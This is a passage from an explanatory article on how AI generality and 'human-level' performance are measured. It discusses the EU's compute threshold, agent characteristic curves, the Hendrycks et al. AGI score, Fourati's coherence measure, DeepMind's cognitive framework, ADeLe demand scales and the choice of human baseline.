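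In July 2025, shortly before these duties took effect, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explained how regulators would apply the definition. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), the main criterion is that training the model took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

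A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't show what it can do, and the Commission treats it only as an indication. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model above the threshold doesn't qualify as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or increasing the resolution of images. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is general enough. The Commission also had considerable room in choosing the threshold, which it raised tenfold from its draft.

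Such a threshold is still useful because developers can estimate the computation before they start training. In disputed cases, regulators have to return to the Act's wording and decide how many distinct tasks a model can do. When the European Commission (2025) consulted on the guidelines, it said they would not be binding and would change with the technology. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

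### One task or 9,900?

A weakness of these definitions is that the number of tasks depends on how we divide them. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a social media company that uses a language model to translate messages. We could describe the model's use as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". The model seems to have many purposes if we choose the broadest description, but so does ordinary encryption software, which banks, shops and messaging services all use. If we choose the most precise description, the model has only one purpose, because everything it does is next-token prediction.

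We can also divide translation into smaller tasks. A program that translates between any two of 100 languages does one task, or 100 × 99 = 9,900 tasks if we count each direction between two languages separately. Suppose translation is one of ten tasks on a list, and the program can do none of the others. It passes 10% of the list. If we replace "translation" with the 9,900 directions, the same program passes 9,900 of 9,909 tasks, or 99.9%, and would meet almost any requirement to pass most tasks.

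Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reduce this problem by grouping related tasks into areas, so 9,900 kinds of translation would probably count as one. But someone has to decide where each area begins and ends. They treat driving as one area, although they describe a self-driving car as planning routes, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. If each of these counted as a separate area, Waymo's car might move up a level.

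El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour measuring a system's generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask it to do. As a rough guide, they suggest counting the functions in its API, the interface through which other programs use it. This count is easy to check because anyone can look the functions up. But a calculator program might offer 40 functions and a language model only one, which accepts any text and continues it. On a strict count, the calculator would be 40 times as general. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some functions are more general than others and that their definition isn't fully rigorous.

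El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss weighting uses by the revenue they bring in. According to a leaked document they cite, OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed to regard a system as general once it generated hundreds of billions of dollars. Splitting translation into 9,900 parts doesn't change this measure, because total revenue stays the same. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that Google's advertising system, which brought in about $238 billion in 2023, would then count as much more general than any language model.

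Economists developed measures of diversity to study freedom of choice. If a system already translates from Danish to Norwegian, adding Danish to Swedish would raise its score on these measures only a little, because the two tasks are similar. But using the measures requires an agreed distance between every two tasks.

### Success plotted against difficulty

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues judged generality by whether a system can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty, whatever their subject. By this measure, a system can be general without being very capable, as long as it does all the easy tasks.

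We first give each task a difficulty and work out what share of the tasks at each difficulty the system solves. The graph of this share against difficulty is the agent characteristic curve. If ψ(h) is the share solved at difficulty h, then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

first moment M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh,

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²),

generality Γ = 1 / S.

The symbol ∫ means a sum over all difficulties. Capability is the area under the curve. The first moment adds up the same successes but weights each by its difficulty, so it is larger when the successes are on harder tasks.

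An agent can't solve more than 100% of the tasks at any difficulty, so an agent with a capability of 5 has the smallest possible moment if it solves every task of difficulty 0 to 5 and nothing harder. That minimum is 5²/2 = 12.5, and for a capability of Ψ it is Ψ²/2. The quantity 2M − Ψ² is twice the amount by which an agent's moment M exceeds the minimum, so spread measures how far the agent is from solving every task up to its capability and none beyond it.

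Here are three agents on a scale from 0 to 10, all with a capability of 5:

| Tasks solved | Moment | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 5, none above | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Half at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| None up to 5, all above | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the second agent, the area is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the moment is 0.5 × 10²/2 = 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. The last column gives a version for comparing tests with different scales, 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ)), where q is the greatest difficulty in the test.

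If an agent's success rate never rises as tasks get harder, spread is the standard deviation of the difficulty at which the agent starts to fail. The second agent behaves as if it started to fail at difficulty 0 half the time and at difficulty 10 the other half, so the average and the standard deviation are both 5.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes today's general-purpose systems as "jagged" because their abilities vary widely between tasks, and says this makes them hard to assess with a single metric. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 5, and another solves every task up to difficulty 6 except those between 1 and 2. Both have a capability of 5, but we can tell them apart by their spread, which is 0 for the first and 2.83 for the second.

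A system with no spread is easy to predict. If it solves one task, it also solves every easier one, and of two such systems, the more capable can do everything the other can. In an earlier paper that measured generality by the steepness of the curve, *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) consider this predictability an advantage for safety, since users of an automated assistant want to know that it will handle all the easy jobs. But they also point out that, with capability held constant, a more general system does worse on the hardest tasks, some of which may be the most dangerous to get wrong.

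Burden and Hernández-Orallo use the area under the curve instead of average success because adding tasks that a system can't solve lowers its average. One simple learning program in their data had an average of 0.28 and an area of 3.32. If testers kept adding tasks it could never solve, its average would approach zero, but its area would stay at 3.32.

### People, programs, monkeys and rats

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes in which they had to find a route through as many dots as possible. They based each maze's difficulty on features such as its size and the number of steps. The average normalised generality was 0.31, so people did better on the easier mazes, but not consistently. About 13% had a value below zero, which means they tended to fail the easier mazes and solve the harder ones. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03.

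The researchers suggest that some people used strategies that work only on certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. Chance may also be part of the explanation. If someone solves all but one of 23 mazes evenly spaced in difficulty, her normalised generality is 1 if she misses the hardest and −1 if she misses the easiest. A moment's inattention could therefore move a very capable person from one end of the scale to the other.

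In a second test, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed letter series from the C-test, with difficulty measured by the complexity of each series. People's average normalised generality was 0.45, and more capable people tended to be more general (a correlation of 0.36). Two of the programs looked only for regular steps through the alphabet. They did well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series with regular steps but failed easy series that followed other patterns.

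Programs that gave the same letter every time mostly had low generality, as they should. The program that always answered "a" scored higher because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy questions. With so few questions, a useless program can look fairly general by luck.

The researchers also reanalysed a study of vision in people, macaques and six neural networks. Each saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. People were both the most capable and the most general. People and macaques were right more than 60% of the time on every one of the easiest pictures, but none of the networks were. The study is from 2018, so its networks are old. The pictures also varied little in difficulty, which may explain why capability and generality were so strongly correlated (0.92).

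Machines were more general than people when tested in the small artificial environments where people did no better than a simple learning program.

The rat data come from a memory test in which ten rats had to tell a new smell from the ones they had already smelled, up to 72 in all. Scientists usually score such tests by how many smells a rat gets right before its first mistake, which assumes the rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails. Most of the rats instead had a nearly flat curve, with some mistakes early in the test and many correct choices late in it. The number of smells a rat had to remember did little to predict whether it would succeed.

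### A similar formula with a different result

Dhar and colleagues, who define generality as average success over a distribution of tasks, also discuss agent characteristic curves. They argue that an average is not enough, because one system may fail only trivial tasks and another only the hardest, and both can have the same average. They therefore add a measure of spread, which they describe as following the one from 2021:

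S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. Generality is again 1 divided by S.

Despite the similar form, this formula measures something else. It shows how close the successes are to each other, and it doesn't matter whether they are at the easy end of the scale. The results for the same three agents, and for a fourth that solves everything, are as follows:

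| Tasks solved | Average success | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 5, none above | 50% | 0 | 3.23 |
| Half at every difficulty | 50% | 5 | 6.45 |
| None up to 5, all above | 50% | 7.07 | 3.23 |
| All up to 10 | 100% | 0 | 9.13 |

Under the 2025 formula, an agent that solves all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones scores as exactly as general as one that does the reverse. The agent that solves everything scores as the least general of the four, because its successes cover the widest range of difficulty. An agent that could solve only the easiest tenth of the tasks would have a spread of 0.29 and score as more general than all four.

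Dhar and colleagues say that a small spread means success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline. This is true of the 2021 formula but not of their own formula. Their argument against relying on averages is still sound, and the first three rows of the table illustrate it.

### Where the difficulties come from

The 2021 measure avoids some of the problems with counting tasks, but it needs a difficulty scale, and different scales can give different results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues showed this with 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. On one scale, a flower is difficult if the flowers most similar to it belong to other species. On another, it is difficult if a program needs a long chain of yes-or-no questions to classify it. The most capable program was a neural network on the first scale and a much simpler statistical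 method on the second. The most general program also differed between the two scales.

The spacing of the difficulties matters even if everyone agrees on the order of the tasks. Suppose we replace each difficulty h with h²/10. The scale still runs from 0 to 10 and the tasks keep their order, but a difficulty of 5 becomes 2.5. The three agents that had a capability of 5 now have capabilities of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, although each solves the same tasks as before. The agent that solved all the easy tasks still has no spread, because its successes fill the easy end of the scale however we stretch it. The spacing therefore affects every value of generality except perfect generality, which depends only on the order of the tasks.

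For its time horizons, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so its graph of success against that time is an agent characteristic curve. If success falls with a slope of β for each doubling of the time, the spread is about 1.81/β doublings. That gives 3.0 doublings for the earlier example with a slope of 0.6, and 3.9 for the curve fitted to OpenAI's internal research tasks.

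A wide spread could mean that OpenAI's agents are uneven, or that the time humans take is a poor guide to how difficult this work is for the agents. Similarly, the rats may have patchy memories, or the number of smells may have little to do with how hard a choice is. We can't tell from the formula alone which explanation is right, because it assumes the difficulty values are correct.

If we estimate difficulty from the results of many systems, as item response theory does, a system's generality depends on which other systems took the test. The 2021 measure was partly an attempt to avoid this. In their grid world, Burden and Hernández-Orallo measured difficulty with a robot that moves at random. If it reaches the goal in 30% of attempts, the task's difficulty is 0.7. This works for small grids. But for most tasks people care about, such as writing a contract, a program that acts at random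 would almost never succeed, so nearly all of these tasks would have a difficulty close to 1.

The spread also depends on how we divide the tasks. If half the tasks at every difficulty are translation, the translation program solves half the tasks at each level, and its spread is 5 on the scale from 0 to 10. If we split translation into more tasks, so that it makes up 90% of the tasks at every difficulty, the spread falls to 3 and the program appears more general. Its normalised generality is 0 in both cases, so the normalised measure is safer here.

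Neither version measures performance in subjects that are missing from the test. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their approach doesn't capture whether a system can work in very different areas. A program that solved every letter series up to some difficulty would get a perfect score for generality, even if it could do nothing else. To find out whether it could also plan a journey or read an X-ray, someone would have to add those tasks to the test and decide how difficult they are compared with a letter series.

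## Can people and AI systems be placed on the same scale?

A test of generality could cover the abilities that psychologists have listed for people, which would also let us compare an AI system with a person ability by ability. Researchers have tried scoring a system against an imagined adult, ranking it within a sample of real people, and rating the questions instead of the test-takers.

### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

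Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental skills. Their list of skills comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises about a century of research on how people's test scores are related.

The theory has three levels. The lowest level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples or finding a path through a maze. Psychologists group narrow abilities into a broad one when people who do well at some of them tend to do well at the rest. The broad abilities are correlated too, so the general factor forms the top level. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

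Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points, so a perfect score is 100%. They divided each ability's points among narrower skills. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
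| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Some early texts give GPT-5's total as 58%.

The scores within each ability are uneven too. GPT-5 got all 4 points for recognising speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. For retrieving memories, both models got 4 of the 6 points for quickly producing ideas and words, but none of the 4 for avoiding made-up answers. Neither model scored any points on the tests of storing memories, which include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day.

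Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can then mark a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to train for than a benchmark, but two people could mark the same system differently.

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score describes a model that was a year old by then, and newer models may have filled some of the gaps.

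### What should a zero cost?

In a total score, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead. A system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, though they say a kind of amnesia would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the total itself. The usual average, or arithmetic mean, adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero:

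| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in all ten abilities | 90% | 90% |
| 100% in nine, 0% in one | 90% | 0% |
| 100% in nine, 1% in one | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% in all ten abilities | 10% | 10% |

The geometric mean separates the first two profiles, as Fourati wants. But it ranks a system with low but above-zero scores in all ten areas above one with perfect scores in nine and zero in the tenth.

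Fourati therefore uses a family of averages that includes both:

Mₚ = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions. If p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is pulled down even further by low scores. The final score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. It is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

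The formula doesn't work with zeros because 0 can't be raised to a negative power, so Fourati replaces them with one millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on this choice. It would be 31% with one thousandth and 8% with one billionth.

The final score depends less on this tiny number, but it still changes a lot when an ability rises slightly above zero. The GPT-5 scores in the first table give a final score of about 23%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% instead of 0% for storing memories, with nothing else changed, the final score would have been about 36%. Raising only its speed score from 30% to 100% would have brought the final score to just 26% or so. A marker's decision about whether a very poor memory deserves any credit can therefore affect the final score more than a large improvement in another ability.

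Fourati supports the new score by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that followed Chollet's original ARC. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. The comparison is weak evidence because the percentage on any puzzle set depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. Scores also change quickly with newer models. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives a score of 52.9% for GPT-5.2.

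### Ranking a system among people

Hendrycks and colleagues define a score of 100% by describing what an adult should be able to do. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, object that earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

They name ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluation has three stages:

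1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and include some that people find easy and some that they find hard. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. Testers work out what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and combine the ten results into a profile.

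Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They want to cover the full range of human ability, but they also want to know how well systems will handle real situations, which often require knowledge people gain through education and adult experience.

A percentile is easy to understand, but it depends on how much people differ from each other. Suppose people average 98% on a test of counting objects, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A system that scores 96% is 2 points below the average but outperforms only about 2% of people. On a logic test with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points, a system that scores 45% is 15 points below the average but outperforms about 16% of people.

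Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Few people meet that standard. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, about 1 in 11 would be. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% on their scale represents someone who has mastered every area they test, not a typical college graduate.

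The framework paper profiles only invented systems, partly because several faculties lack good tests. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Burnell and colleagues asked for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

One of the winning entries for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games that zxsimon, one of its designers, describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one game, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. A small Claude model wrote that it could no longer finish its farm in time and that deciding to build it had been a critical mistake, but it continued building.

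The other game is a simplified Pokémon battle in which the player must discover which creatures beat which. All five people who tried the games found them easy, while some leading models struggled. Five testers are enough to show that some people can do a task, but far too few to produce the percentiles that the framework requires. zxsimon also doubts that the scores predict performance at real work.

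In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of 544 simple questions about text and pictures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the five best models got 96 to 98% right with one attempt per question. The questions come in groups of four variants, and under the main measure a model passes a group only if it gets all four right in repeated attempts. The same models averaged 85.6% on that measure.

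Rojas gives no human score to compare with this result, which looks poor for such easy questions. A person who makes a careless mistake on 2% of questions would get at least one question wrong in about 8% of the groups, even with a single attempt at each question.

### Rating the questions

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), a method that rates each question by what it demands of whoever answers it. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

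Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above and gives three example questions for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

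Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and settled on a joint rating for each. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

Once the questions have ratings, Zhou and colleagues find a system's ability on a scale, such as knowledge of natural science, as follows:

1. They keep only the questions where no other demand is higher. A chemistry question rated 4 for science and 5 for mathematics is left out, because a wrong answer might be due to the mathematics.
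2. They work out what share of the remaining questions the system gets right at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve.
3. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the 3,785 questions that remained on the natural science scale right, and its ability was 4.3. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, its overall accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Unlike in item response theory, the ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

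The method gives a separate result for each scale, so it can show what made models differ. Among the 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues tested, larger models had more knowledge. Models that reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics and forming new concepts. They were also better at understanding other minds, which surprised the researchers.

The ratings also show that many common benchmarks require abilities they aren't meant to test, or have too few questions at some levels of the ability they are meant to test. TempReason and TruthQuest, for example, each target one area but also demand a lot in others. Questions from the GRE and GMAT, two admissions tests for graduate study, had low ratings on every scale. Most benchmarks required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so a high average across them is little evidence of either ability.

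We can predict whether a system will succeed on a new question by comparing the question's demands with the system's abilities. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is well below the question's demand.

To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model, using the ratings of past questions and whether the model got them right. On familiar tasks, the program separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, and its probabilities were more accurate. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, it did substantially better than the alternatives, which analysed the text of the questions directly. They think this is because general demands such as logical reasoning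 appear in every kind of task, while features of the wording that help with one task may not help with another.

The models in these results date from early 2025 or before. If a newer model gets most level 5 questions right, its curve won't cross 50% within the range of the test. The scales have no upper limit, so testers could add harder questions without changing the older models' measured abilities much, but someone would have to write them and describe the new levels.

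People could also get ability levels on these scales by answering the same questions. Nobody is likely to answer all 16,108, but Zhou and colleagues got consistent results for language models with a much smaller selection.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a less detailed set of scales in 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine human abilities, including language, vision and handling objects, with five levels for each. The top level corresponds to full human ability.

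### Does a test for people work on a machine?

All of these methods rely on the assumption that a test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), an opinion piece from the University of Sydney, calls the use of human ability tests for AI "fundamentally misleading".

One reason to doubt that people and AI systems can be placed on the same scale is that they may succeed at the same task in different ways. In one of the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues use for working memory, the test-taker is given the list 10, 20, 30, adds 40 to the end and reverses it. Someone who hears the list has to remember it while changing it, which is why the task measures working memory. A language model has the list in its input, like a person who is allowed to write it down. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but this doesn't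 show that they have the ability that the task measures in people.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system makes up for a weakness with an unrelated strength. For example, developers put a whole project's files into a model's prompt because it can't remember them from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count this as long-term memory, because it takes a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also advise testers to reword questions or use similar ones to catch memorised answers.

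Burnell and colleagues take the opposite view of contortions. They measure what a system achieves and deliberately ignore how it does so, so they would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. But they admit that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. If an assistant only needs to remember appointments, it doesn't matter whether it keeps them in a file. But relying on files matters when predicting whether it could learn a new job over several months, because notes that work for a day may become unmanageable after a year.

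A second reason for doubt is that the ten broad abilities come from correlations found in people, which may not hold for machines. GPT-5, for example, recognised speech well but scored zero for rhythm. Studies of language models have found different numbers of factors, and Zhou and colleagues say the results can change within months as new models are added to the sample.

People's abilities also depend on each other in ways that a machine's may not. Fourati penalises uneven profiles partly because, in people, a severe weakness in one ability holds back the rest. Someone who had never been able to form lasting memories couldn't learn calculus. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories but full marks for mathematics, because it learned mathematics in training, before the test. Its weakness limits what it can learn afterwards but doesn't cancel what it already knows, although a geometric mean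 would imply that it does.

Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing scales for their meaning instead of their correlations. They wanted abilities that make sense for both people and machines, and they consider working memory and processing speed not very informative for AI. Leaving those two out of the score that Hendrycks and colleagues use changes GPT-5's result to 62.5% (50 points out of 80), while GPT-4 stays at about 27%.

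Zhou and colleagues have not yet shown that their scales measure separate demands. Across the questions they rated, most demands were only weakly or moderately correlated, but the demand for forming new concepts correlated above 0.8 with two of the others. They say that questions can be high on one scale in a highly correlated pair and low on the other, but that such questions are rare, so future versions should include more of them.

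Burnell and colleagues call their ten faculties a hypothesis and expect to revise them. Machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers, and some human faculties may not matter for machines. Burnell and colleagues also say researchers still have to show that a weakness in one faculty leads to failures in real tasks. zxsimon makes a similar point about tests in general. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test scores to success at work, but little such evidence exists for language models.

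A model's failure on an easy task can still be informative. If a model can't count the people in a photograph, it is unsuitable for counting people, whatever the test measures in humans. It is harder to use the result to predict something else, such as how well the model would read a map.

### Which people?

"Human level" also depends on which people are tested. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one well-educated adult and exclude the combined knowledge of all such adults. Burnell and colleagues use the spread of results among adults with a secondary education, while DeepMind's 2023 levels are based only on adults who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Danish better than 99% of all adults may be worse than every professional translator, because most adults don't know any Danish.

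Which people an AI system should be compared with depends on the question. A company that wants to replace its translators with an AI system should compare the system with those translators. To find out whether a system could do research that no individual could, we would have to compare it with a team of experts.

People easily confuse what each person can do with what at least one person in a group can do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a study showing that people without training can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2. In the forum post about the human baseline, the poster asks why it is nevertheless so low, with only two to five out of nine people finding the intended solution. The poster also notes that the participants are sometimes described as "STEM Professionals", so they may not be typical adults.

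Suppose each of nine people has a 40% chance of solving any given task, independently of the others. At least two of them will solve it 93% of the time, and at least one will solve it 99% of the time. A model that solves 60% of the tasks would do much better than the average member of this group, but the group could solve many tasks that the model couldn't. Counting a task as solved if anyone in the group solves it is pass@k applied to people. For a fair comparison, the model should get nine attempts too, or we should compare its single attempt with one person's.
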